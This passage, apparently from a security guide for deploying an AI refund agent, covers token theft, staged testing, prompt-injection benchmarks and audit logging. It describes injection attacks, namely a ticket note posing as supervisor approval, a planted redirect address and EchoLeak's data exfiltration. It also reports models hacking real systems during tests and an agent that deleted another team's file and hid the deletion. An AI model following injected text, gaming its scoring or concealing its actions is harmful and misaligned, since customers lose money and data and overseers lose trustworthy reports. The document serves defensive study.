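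Both sides have to support DPoP. Vanta (2024), which sells compliance software, reported in February that new connections to the login company Okta were failing because Okta had begun to require DPoP by default for new applications and Vanta didn't support it. Vanta told customers to untick the box that required it. DPoP also doesn't stop an agent from misusing its own token, because the agent's software will sign any call the model requests.

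### The Salesloft Drift breach

Many businesses use Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, to talk to potential customers on their websites. It connects to their other systems, including the customer database Salesforce. In 2025 attackers stole the tokens for those connections.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant investigated and found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens that linked Drift to its customers' software. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The data included support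 cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities. The attackers searched it for passwords and keys to other cloud services. They also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Larsen told reporters that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. The following month, CyberScoop reported in *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* that nearly 40 companies had disclosed that the attacks involved them.

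Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published the most detailed account by a victim. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August. They studied it for several days, counting the support cases and looking up the limits on automated requests. On 17 August they copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August, then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, though it saw no suspicious use of them. Some customers paste credentials into support cases even though Cloudflare doesn't ask them to, and the refund agent's tickets may contain credentials too.

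The attackers used the access that companies had granted to the chat agent and did not need to trick it. Several controls would have reduced the damage.

The best evidence is for restricting where a token works. Attackers tried a stolen Drift token against Okta's Salesforce system and failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits this control above all others. Okta sells security products, but this control was a Salesforce setting, and Salesloft has confirmed that genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of addresses. However, Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that the control can take days or weeks to set up, and many SaaS vendors don't offer it. It would also have failed if the attackers had sent their requests from Drift's own servers. For the retailer, accepting the payments token only from the gateway's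 address would also stop anyone from using the token elsewhere to avoid the caps.

Removing old tokens would have protected the security company Zscaler. It had stopped using Drift in July, but its token was still active, and the attackers used it to take customer data. Zscaler had planned to retire the token by the end of August.

Narrower permissions would probably have helped too. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which does not seem to require access to the text of every support case. A cap on the number of records would have made a three-minute export impossible.

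The case for shorter tokens and DPoP is less clear. The attackers returned to Cloudflare's system over nearly five days, far longer than a one-hour token lasts. But Drift also had refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens, and Salesloft revoked both kinds on 20 August. Okta argues that DPoP prevents this kind of replay, but it would have done so here only if the attackers had not also taken the secret keys. They may have been able to take them, because they had been inside the systems where Drift kept its tokens. A company that uses DPoP should therefore keep the keys in hardware from which they can't be exported.

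Attackers used the same method again within months. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* recounts how, starting in late October 2025, they stole and replayed tokens from Gainsight, another application that connects to Salesforce.

### When an agent's needs are hard to predict

When an agent's task is narrow, the access it needs can be listed in advance even if the agent works out the steps itself. The refund agent may check the payment before or after the ticket, but a refund for one lamp still concerns one customer and one payment. A common objection to least privilege is that nobody can predict what an agent will need, since its value lies in choosing its own steps. This objection is much stronger for a general assistant, which might summarise complaints in the morning and plan a warehouse move in the afternoon.

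When an agent occasionally needs more access, the usual solution is to grant it temporarily. Microsoft recommends a minimal permanent role, with extra permissions granted for a specific task and removed automatically when it ends. For example, an agent handling a ticket about returned goods may need to check whether the warehouse has the item. It could get ten minutes' access to the record for that order instead of permanent access to all warehouse records. Large refunds can work the same way. The agent has no standing permission to refund more than $500, but if a reviewer approves a $900 refund, it receives permission to issue that amount once, to the card used for the purchase.

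Each temporary grant of access adds a delay and another point of failure, and the system that issues the grants becomes a valuable target for attackers. If a person approved each of the 25 warehouse requests at two minutes apiece, the reviewers' two-hour daily workload would grow by 50 minutes, and they would have more prompts that they might approve without reading. Temporary access also needs a working expiry mechanism. Microsoft warns that without one, the access becomes permanent in practice.

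Automatic grants save staff time, but they protect very little if the agent only has to ask for a permission to get it. A hidden instruction that can make the model misuse a permission can also make it request one. The grant should depend on something the agent doesn't control, such as whether the ticketing system has linked the ticket to a return.

The agent will still sometimes need access that nobody foresaw. The software should then refuse the call and pass the ticket to a member of staff, and the technical owner should read the refusals each week. If the software keeps refusing to open delivery records for honest complaints about late parcels, the owner can add that permission. Until then, those customers will wait longer for an answer.

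## Testing an agent before it may change live records

Caps limit what a faulty agent can cost, but the retailer also needs to know how often its refund agent will be wrong, ideally before the agent pays anyone. It can't test everything the agent might do. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) points out that the same input can produce different outputs, and that neither defenders nor attackers can see exactly where a model's behaviour changes. Tests can therefore only estimate the agent's error rate, and a careful deployer gives the agent more freedom in steps as the estimates improve.

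### Five stages

| Stage | What the agent can do | What must be true before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy with invented data | Anything, but only in test accounts | The register entry is complete, and an engineer has tried to reach a live system from the copy and failed |
| 2. Read-only use | Read live tickets and records, and save its decisions to a file | The agent handled 1,500 invented tickets without a serious error, hostile test tickets caused no loss, and its live tokens can't write or send |
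| 3. Proposed writes | Propose refunds and replies on 100 tickets a day, which staff carry out | The agent agreed with staff on 1,500 live tickets, or staff accept that it was right where they differed |
| 4. Limited live writes | Handle 100 tickets a day, with refunds up to $100 | Staff carried out its proposals on 1,500 tickets without finding a serious error, and a supervisor has stopped the agent in a drill |
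| 5. Full use | Handle 500 tickets a day, with refunds up to $500 | The agent worked for 20 days at stage 4 without a serious error, including any that customers reported later |

A serious error here means paying the wrong person or the wrong amount, refusing money the retailer owes, or revealing someone's data. A clumsy reply doesn't count. The retailer chose these figures itself, and a company whose agent books meeting rooms could reasonably be less strict.

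The copy in stage 1 has to be separate from the live systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A refund agent could make the same kind of mistake and issue real refunds if its test copy still contained a live payments key. Telling the agent that it is in a test does not prevent this, so the test accounts should have their own credentials, which the live services reject.

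Read-only use adds little work, because staff are answering the same tickets anyway and someone only has to compare their decisions with the agent's. Some of the differences will turn out to be staff errors. Stage 3 takes more time because staff carry out the agent's proposals themselves. At two writes per ticket and 30 seconds per write, 100 tickets take about an hour and 40 minutes a day, for 15 working days. Stage 3 is worth doing even after a good result in stage 2, because an agent that only reads never has to deal with a refund that fails halfway or a customer who writes back. In stage 3, those problems appear while a person still controls the payment.

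Embedded agents don't always fit this plan. If the vendor offers no test account, the retailer can start at stage 3, provided the product lets the agent draft an action without taking it. If the product can't do that either, the first live writes serve as the test, so they should be few and small.

### Testing ordinary work

The tests must separately check whether the agent does ordinary work correctly and whether it stays within bounds when someone sends it malicious text. A good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

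Public benchmarks give a rough idea of ordinary performance. CRMArena-Pro, which Salesforce's researchers published in May 2025, tests agents on 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and pricing, using a simulated company's customer database. The leading agents, including one that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about 58 percent of the tasks when the request contained everything they needed, but about 35 percent when they had to ask for missing details. Customers often forget to give an order number, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to a refund agent.

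τ²-bench, a benchmark from the customer-service company Sierra, is closer to the retailer's work. In its retail section, a second language model plays a customer who wants a return, an exchange or a cancellation. The agent has to follow a written policy, and the scoring compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 86.2 percent of these tasks. Even at that strong pass rate, the retailer would have 69 failed tickets a day. Benchmark tasks are usually harder than the average ticket, so the real number would probably be lower.

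Both results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists professional knowledge work among the areas that improved most over the previous versions. A retailer choosing a model today can use the 2025 scores to see which tasks are hard (those with missing information), but should not use them to estimate its own error rate.

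Newer tests also examine how an agent reaches its result. In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring through a shortcut without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took such shortcuts in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. One agent, tasked with freeing up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A refund agent that the retailer judges by closed tickets could similarly close them without solving anything. The choice of model therefore matters even between two that do equally well on ordinary benchmarks.

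The retailer still needs its own test tickets, which it can base on old tickets by replacing the names and orders with invented ones. Someone has to write down the right outcome for each ticket before the agent sees it. The test should then check the payment and customer records, because an agent can write "I've refunded your $60" without issuing the refund. Rare cases should appear more often in the test than they do in practice. Examples include two customers named Martin, a second request for the same refund, and an order paid partly with a gift card.

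The agent should also attempt each ticket several times. An agent that gets a ticket right 90 percent of the time has a 43 percent chance of getting it right eight times in a row. In a 2024 predecessor of τ²-bench, an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

### When a ticket contains instructions for the agent

An indirect prompt injection in a ticket can look ordinary. Suppose a customer receives a $450 table undamaged but claims in her ticket that it arrived broken. She adds a few lines addressed to the automated assistant and formatted like an internal note, saying that a supervisor has already confirmed the damage and that no photo is needed. A support employee would find this odd, but the agent may treat the note as fact and pay the claim.

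Every access control would allow that refund, and none of them checks why the agent decided to issue it. The token is genuine and covers refunds, and the payment belongs to the customer on the ticket. The amount matches the price, is below $500, and fits within the hourly caps.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests this kind of attack on agents that use business software. In one example, an employee asks an agent to update a customer's account note and email a summary to the account's owner. An attacker has already added a line to the note that gives a different address for summaries, and the agent sends the summary there. The employee asked for an email and the agent has permission to send one, so only the recipient is wrong.

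The benchmark has 215 such scenarios across 24 products, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A language model wrote the attacks and had up to five tries at each scenario. The attacks succeeded in 32 percent of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 81 percent against Gemini 3 Flash, with six other models in between. The paper describes these rates as an upper bound because of how the scenarios were selected. It was written by employees of StackOne, which sells software integrations for agents. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the percentages.

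In the same study, attacks that tried to change a tool's other settings or draw the agent into using additional tools succeeded at most 2 percent of the time when the user's request set an explicit limit such as "update ONLY the description". The retailer can easily apply this finding, and its standing instructions should be equally exact about what the agent may do on a refund ticket. Explicit limits didn't protect against attacks that changed a recipient or the content of a message, so they can't replace the other safeguards.

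### EchoLeak

The best-documented enterprise case is EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's email and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Aim's researchers sent an email from outside the organisation that contained instructions for Copilot. Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, followed the instructions, collected internal data and encoded it in a request that an attacker could observe. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

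Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known use of it against customers, so it is evidence of what was possible in a widely used product, not of actual losses.

The attack needed only Copilot's ability to read data and a way for information to get out, not permission to change records. Stage 2 of the retailer's plan carries the same risk, because the agent then reads real tickets and real customer records for the first time. The retailer should block all the agent's outbound routes at that stage, including ones that are easy to forget, such as loading an image from a web address.

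### What attack tests have found

Testing an agent only against known attacks can make it look safer than it is, and NIST's January 2025 tests are still a clear example. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, on a public set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest known attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model in one of the four settings, and the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks that the attackers had not used for practice. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model is long out of date, but the reason for the jump still applies, because developers train models to resist known attacks and real attackers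 look for new ones.

Public contests are one way to find new attacks. Gray Swan ran one in late 2025 with the UK and US institutes and several AI companies, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues report that every model failed at least some of the time. Real attackers would usually find it harder, because contestants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions five further rounds, the latest in August 2026.

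Current models do much better. The Decoder reports that in Gray Swan's benchmark, 2.0 percent of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol's resistance to indirect injection at 97.13 percent in October 2026.

| Test | What the figure measures | Result |
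|---|---|---|
| NIST, January 2025 | Success of the strongest new attack | 81% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Public contest, late 2025 | Share of all attempts that worked | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| AgentRedBench, June 2026 | Share of scenarios where an attack worked, with up to five tries | 32% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 81% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Gray Swan benchmark, mid-2026 | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% (Claude Opus 5) |
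| OpenAI, October 2026 | Share of attacks that the model resisted | 97.13% (GPT-6 Sol) |

These figures measure different things, so a buyer can't use them to rank models across the rows. Even a single model's results vary widely. In the contest, 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but The Decoder reports that a single very strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against it 4.7 percent of the time. Results also depend on how the agent works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers got through within 200 attempts 78.6 percent of the time, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards. A vendor that quotes one percentage should be able to explain which attacks, how many attempts and what kind of agent it covers.

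The same questions apply to a test with no failures. Opus 5 had none in 129 browser scenarios, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of about 2.3 percent. The security vendor PromptArmor advertises *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in finding such attacks, but if its claim is right, the model would have had a perfect score on every other known benchmark.

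### Describing a hostile test

The retailer's own tests should include attacks written for its refund agent. NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Maia Hamin and four co-authors, offers a common vocabulary for describing them. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the refund agent, a test description might be:

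- **Stage:** live use, since the retailer doesn't train the model.
- **Goal:** an undeserved refund, another customer's data, or a stalled queue. NIST's 2025 edition would call these attacks on integrity, privacy and availability.
- **Capability:** the attacker can write tickets and attach files but can't edit the standing instructions.
- **Knowledge:** the attacker knows the published returns policy and, in a harder version, the names of the agent's tools.

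A description like this helps reveal gaps in the testing. If every hostile ticket in the set asks for money, nobody has tested whether the agent would give away an address. The draft may still change, so the retailer should record which version it used.

Testers should report attack success rates separately for each attacker goal. CAISI tested its agent against five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent, but both success and harm varied widely between tasks. An attack that obtains a $60 refund one time in ten may matter less to the retailer than one that reveals a stranger's home address one time in a hundred.

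The retailer should also run the hostile tickets twice, first against the model with its safeguards off and then against the complete system. The first run shows how many of the tickets the safeguards need to stop, and the second shows whether they stop them. The entry condition for stage 2 applies to the second result.

### What a clean result proves

If an agent handles 1,500 invented tickets without a serious error, the calculation used for the 80 large refunds gives an upper bound of about 0.2 percent on its true error rate, with 95 percent confidence. An agent with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)^1,500 chance of such a clean run, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/1,500. At 500 tickets a day, an error rate of 0.2 percent would still mean an average of one ticket with a serious error every day, or five in a five-day week. A single error among the 1,500 would raise the bound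 to about 0.32 percent, or about eight such tickets a week.

More testing lowers the bound slowly. To show with the same confidence that the agent makes at most one serious error in 10,000 tickets, or 20 working days, the retailer would need 30,000 tickets without a serious error, which would take 60 working days of full traffic. Few companies will wait that long, so the later stages limit the size of refunds as well as their number.

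The bound also holds only for tickets like the ones in the test. If the invented tickets follow the normal mix, only about 12 of the 1,500 involve refunds above $500. Twelve correct results in a row are consistent with an error rate as high as 22 percent, so the retailer would need to add more large refunds to learn much about how the agent handles them. A test set written in March may also not resemble the tickets that arrive after Christmas.

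The success rate of a single attack understates the risk from hostile tickets, because an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works 1 percent of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. An attacker can send 100 tickets with little effort, and if they were spread over a week, they might not stand out among 500 tickets a day.

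Repeated attacks are not fully independent. If they were, a 4.7 percent success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 would have given attackers a 38 percent chance of at least one success within ten attempts and a 99 percent chance within a hundred. The actual figures were 33.6 and 63 percent, probably because some attacks almost always fail against the model while others often succeed. This is better for the average ticket, but an attacker who finds an attack that works can reuse it. In the contest, some attack templates worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

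The retailer should therefore repeat each hostile ticket many times. When CAISI tried each of its five tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If one attempt in 25 causes a real loss with all the safeguards on, the retailer should change the design before moving on, because an attacker would probably find the same weakness within a day.

### Keeping untrusted text away from outbound actions

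Better models reduce these risks, but no test can show that the risks are gone. Limiting which capabilities an agent has at the same time is more dependable. Security researchers describe a "lethal trifecta", which Claw Times explains as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. EchoLeak needed all three. Meta published a similar rule in October 2025. It says an agent should have at most two of the three without supervision, and it puts changing records in the same category as external communication.

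The refund agent has all three by design. It reads customers' messages, opens customer records, and sends replies and money. The retailer can weaken each one:

| Ingredient | Change to the design | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | One model reads the ticket without any tools and returns only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary code looks up the order, and the part that pays never sees the customer's words | A customer can still lie about a broken lamp |
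| Private data | The agent sees only the record of the customer on the ticket | An attacker can extract only that customer's data |
| Outbound actions | Refunds go only to the card that paid, replies only to the address on the ticket, and replies contain no outside links or images | The agent can still pay the right customer too much |

The change in the first row would have kept the note in the table customer's ticket from reaching the part that decides on payment, because the supervisor's supposed confirmation doesn't fit into an order number or a fixed list of reasons. The retailer would lose some flexibility, since an honest customer's unusual problem wouldn't fit the list either, but those tickets can go to staff.

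If the agent needs all three ingredients, there must be a check between the untrusted text and the outbound action. The check can be human approval, which has the weaknesses shown in experiments, or a filter. Dingeto and Leeney trained a small model to inspect what tools return before the agent reads it. It cut the success rate of attacks on three models by 75 to 77 percentage points without blocking any of the real harmless content in their test, and it also worked on products and attackers left out of its training. But Dziemian and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt can easily bypass defences previously reported to have stopped every attack. A filter is worth adding to the design changes, but it shouldn't be the only protection for the payments tool.

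### When to test again

Test results, like approval records, go out of date when the model, instructions or tools change. Hayum and colleagues note that engineers can fix ordinary software line by line and confirm the fix, but it is hard to confirm that a repair to an agent works in every context. Editing one sentence of the standing instructions can change how the agent handles unrelated tickets.

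| Change | Smallest sensible retest |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Everything in stage 1, then a week of proposed writes |
| Edited standing instructions | All ordinary and hostile tickets in the copy |
| New tool, or a new description of an old one | The permission tests, all hostile tickets, and ordinary tickets that use the tool |
| Vendor update to one of the three products | The permission tests and a sample of ordinary tickets |
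| New source of text, such as attachments | Hostile content placed in that source |
| Higher refund limit | Ordinary and hostile tickets at the new amounts |
| Serious error or attack in live use | A test that reproduces it, then everything in stage 1 |

After an incident, the retailer also has to confirm that the safeguards work before it restarts the agent. NIST, NSA and CISA list verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes activity as one of their ten key practices.

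Vendors may update their products without telling the retailer, so a short nightly test in the copy is useful for detecting problems these updates cause. If the test uses the same 50 tickets every night and an update makes the agent fail on 10 percent of cases like them, the test will almost certainly reveal the problem by the next morning. If the update makes the agent fail on only 1 percent of cases, one night's test has about a 40 percent chance of revealing it. The test depends on the copy receiving the same updates as the live products, which the retailer should ask its vendors to confirm.

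Ordinary test tickets can stay the same for months, but hostile ones go out of date. OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and it trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. A retailer can't match that, but it can add a few new attacks each quarter from published contests and its own suspicious tickets. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof supporting an AI security model that relies on continuous monitoring and updating.

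Retesting takes time, and the model supplier's schedule may not allow for it. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version, the retailer should keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one. If the supplier replaces the old version before then, the agent should go back to proposing writes instead of making them until the tests are finished.

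## Logging and monitoring what an agent does

Even an agent that passed every test will make some mistakes in live use. To find and explain them, the retailer needs an audit log, a protected record of who did what, when and on whose authority. NIST's general control on audit records covers what an investigator would want to know about an ordinary program. A record of an agent's action needs more, because an investigator may have to work out what led the model to choose it.

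### What one record should hold

Priya requested a $60 refund for a customer's broken lamp. The middle column below is a full record of the tool call for that refund. The last column shows how much of that record a software vendor's own log would typically contain.

| Field | Full record | Typical SaaS log |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:01:12 UTC | The same |
| Agent instance | refund-agent, copy 2 | The account or app that made the call |
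| On whose behalf | Priya | Nothing, or only Priya if the agent used her login |
| Task | Ticket 20417, trace tr-7f3a91 | Nothing |
| Tool and arguments | Create refund: payment pay-48213, $60.00, original card | The request, sometimes with all its values |
| Data read | Ticket 20417, customer 3308, payment pay-48213, earlier refunds (none) | A separate entry for each read, if the vendor logs reads |
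| Policy decision | Allowed by rule set 12: order, customer and amount match; within Priya's $100 limit | Nothing, or an error if the tool refused |
| Approval | None needed (act and notify) | Nothing |
| Result | Refund re-90355 created; payment checked at 14:01:15 and shows $60.00 refunded | Success or failure |
| Versions | Exact model version, standing instructions 37, tool description 5 | Nothing |

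An instance is one running copy of the agent. If the retailer runs five copies and one has old instructions, an engineer uses this field to find that copy.

Logs can easily omit the list of data an agent read, but investigators may need it. If a note hidden in a ticket causes the agent to issue a refund, the refund call itself looks normal, and an investigator can trace it to the note only by checking what the agent read.

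The gateway or the software surrounding the agent should write the record, not the model, because the model could report a refund it never made. Storing 3,000 records a day at about two kilobytes each would take roughly two gigabytes a year, so storage costs are no reason to drop fields.

The result field has two parts because sending a refund and paying it are different events. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes separate records for the decision, the instruction, the execution and the observed effect. If the connection drops just after the agent's software sends the refund, a log that records only "refund sent" doesn't show whether the customer got the money. AIREP also compares a fingerprint of the authorised action with a fingerprint of the action that ran. If a reviewer approved $900 and the agent's software sent $1,900, the fingerprints wouldn't match. AIREP is an experimental format by one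 independent researcher, and few vendors are likely to support it soon, but the retailer can still record the four events separately in its own log.

### What three vendors' logs keep

The retailer's vendors are invented, but the documentation of real products shows what it could expect.

For each call a program makes to its customer database, Salesforce can record the user, the connected app, the address called, the data queried and whether the call succeeded. The record has no field for an agent, a task or an approval. If the retailer registers its agent as a separate connected app, the app's ID at least distinguishes the agent's calls from those of other programs.

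Salesforce charges extra for most of its event logs. According to its *Get Started with Event Monitoring*, customers on the main business editions get a few kinds of log free, including logins and total API usage, and can see them for one day. With a paid add-on, they get many more kinds and can see them for up to a year.

Zendesk makes software for support tickets, and its documentation uses "agent" to mean a human support worker, so a page about monitoring agent activity is about staff. Zendesk's *Ticket Audit events reference* shows that a ticket's history records each changed field with its old and new values, which is useful for undoing a mistake. Reads go into a separate access log. That log starts only when an administrator turns it on, so a company that turns it on after an incident can't see earlier reads. In April, Zendesk began giving each entry in the access log its own number,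 but only for customers with a privacy add-on (Zendesk, 2026).

A third log records changes to the Zendesk account itself, such as its users and business rules, and keeps entries indefinitely. It could show that someone loosened a setting the agent depends on. According to Zendesk's *Audit Logs*, API access to this log requires the Enterprise plan.

The payments company Stripe logs each request's parameters and response, so the log includes the refund amount. Stripe shows write requests for 15 months but read requests for only 31 days. If a customer complains after six weeks, the retailer could still see the refund in the log, but not what the agent looked up before issuing it.

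| Product | How long reads are visible | How long changes are visible | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's *Using Event Monitoring* | 1 year by default | 1 year by default | Paid add-on |
| Zendesk | 90 days | In the ticket's history | An administrator must turn on the read log |
| Stripe | 31 days | 15 months | Viewed in Stripe's dashboard |

Some vendors keep much less. Adyen gives customers seven days of payment logs (*What information should I expect to find in API logs?*). Mollie keeps detailed entries for four days and basic ones for 30 (*What are Request Logs?*). The billing company Lago leaves read requests out of its API logs.

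Vendors can keep better records, at least for agents in their own products. Microsoft's audit record for Copilot has fields for the agent's name and version, the model and its version, and each file or email that Copilot read or changed. It also flags files in which Microsoft's software detected injected instructions. The record identifies the prompt and reply by number. Microsoft includes these records in its standard audit service, but charges by the record for other companies' AI applications. The standard service keeps records for 180 days, and longer retention requires the premium service.

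Salesforce advertises that its paid monitoring shows exactly which records and fields its own embedded agents retrieve. A buyer should test that claim by having an agent read a few known records and fields, then checking that the monitoring shows them. The buyer should also check the settings, because an administrator must turn on several features before any data appears, according to Salesforce's *Analyze Agentforce Audit Logs*.

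### Joining the logs with a shared identifier

The full record of one refund is split between the agent's own trace and three vendors' logs. To link them, the agent's software creates a random identifier when it picks up a ticket (tr-7f3a91 in the example). It adds the identifier to every entry in the trace and sends it with each tool call, in whatever field the vendor will preserve. It also saves any number the vendor returns, such as the refund number. An investigator can then search all four logs for the work done on one ticket.

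It is often hard to find a field for the identifier that the vendor preserves. In the ticketing tool, the ticket number already serves as the identifier. Adyen lets customers search by merchant reference, a label the merchant chooses. Salesforce's log has an optional client name that a program can fill in, and this might hold the identifier. Without such a field, the retailer has to match entries by time, account and record number. That usually works for a refund, which has a payment number, but it works badly for reads when several copies of the agent share an account.

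The join fails completely if the vendor's log shows only an employee's name, or if the vendor never logged the reads or has already deleted those records. The retailer can guard against deletion by copying each vendor's log every night into storage it controls, if its subscription allows this.

Vendor logs can also arrive late or incomplete. Salesforce usually delivers its hourly log files three to six hours after an event, and its daily ones the next day. It warns that files can have gaps after an outage or a move between data centres, that late files can contain duplicates, and that the logs "aren't a system of record".

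The agent's own trace should therefore be the main record, and the vendors' logs should be used to check it. Several products already produce such a trace. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes one for an agent that manages cloud systems. The trace records tool calls, model output and approvals. SecureAuth's *Agent Trail*, a gateway log, lets an administrator filter events by agent, instance and user. It deletes events after three months unless the customer forwards them elsewhere.

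The nightly comparison should check for refunds missing from either the agent's trace or the payments log. If a refund appears only in the trace, the customer may not have been paid. A refund made with the agent's credentials but recorded only in the payments log may mean that something else is using those credentials. A comparison like this could have revealed the use of the stolen Drift tokens, though only after the first day's theft.

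### How many organisations can tell agents from people

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security practices, reported in a press release that 68 percent of organisations can't clearly distinguish what AI agents do from what people do (*More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026). The figure is widely quoted, including by Koch and Wellbrock.

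The survey behind it supports a weaker claim. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 32 percent of respondents could distinguish the two "very clearly", so the other 68 percent probably includes some who can do it fairly well. In the same survey, 69 percent agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it, though only 25 percent agreed strongly. The two results are hard to reconcile if the first is reported without the word "very".

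The survey received 228 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. Respondents were also judging their own organisations, and few are likely to have checked their answers against actual logs.

Baron's figures on how agents connect are better evidence because they describe a practice. In the survey, 43 percent of respondents said agents are typically identified by a shared service account when they act, 31 percent said by a human user's identity, and only 36 percent said by a dedicated identity (respondents could choose more than one answer). Shared accounts and human identities both make an agent hard to pick out in vendors' logs, so the problem is common even if 68 percent overstates it.

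Other surveys from the alliance have similar findings and similar weaknesses. In February, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 84 percent of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access, in a survey commissioned by Strata Identity, another identity company. In April, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 82 percent had unknown agents in their systems. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) adds that Token Security commissioned the April survey and that 65 percent of its 418 respondents had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. In a further survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, 47 percent had experienced a security incident involving an agent. The wording and samples differ, so neither 65 nor 47 percent is a dependable incident rate.

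### Making changes to the log visible

Someone who has misused the agent, or made an embarrassing mistake with it, has a reason to edit its log. Tamper-evident storage makes such edits detectable, though it doesn't prevent them.

The usual way to detect changes to a log is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint completely. Each record includes the hash of the record before it. If someone changes record 1,412 so that a $600 refund reads $60, the record's hash no longer matches the one stored in record 1,413.

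A person who controls the whole log can hide a change by quickly recalculating every later hash. Abak therefore adds digital signatures, made with a secret key, and an independent witness that regularly signs the latest hash and the number of records. If someone then deletes the last 50 records, the remaining chain is still consistent, but its length no longer matches the number the witness signed.

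The retailer can get much of this protection cheaply by sending the latest hash and count every hour to an account that its engineers can't change, such as one controlled by its outside accountant. At 3,000 tool calls in eight hours, at most about 375 records would be unprotected at any time. A simpler choice is storage that blocks all edits and deletions for a set period, which large cloud providers offer. Either way, the agent's credentials must not allow it to delete logs. In Salesforce, for example, customers can't change a log entry, but a user with the right permission can delete a whole log file.

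None of this guarantees that a record is accurate or complete. As Abak points out, someone with a valid key can sign a false report or leave events out. The vendor's log helps because the retailer's staff didn't write it.

### What a model's stated reasons can prove

The reason recorded in an agent's trace is usually text the model wrote about its own decision. Vendors nonetheless often promise that their logs explain an agent's behaviour. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, for instance, offers to show what an agent did, when, "and why".

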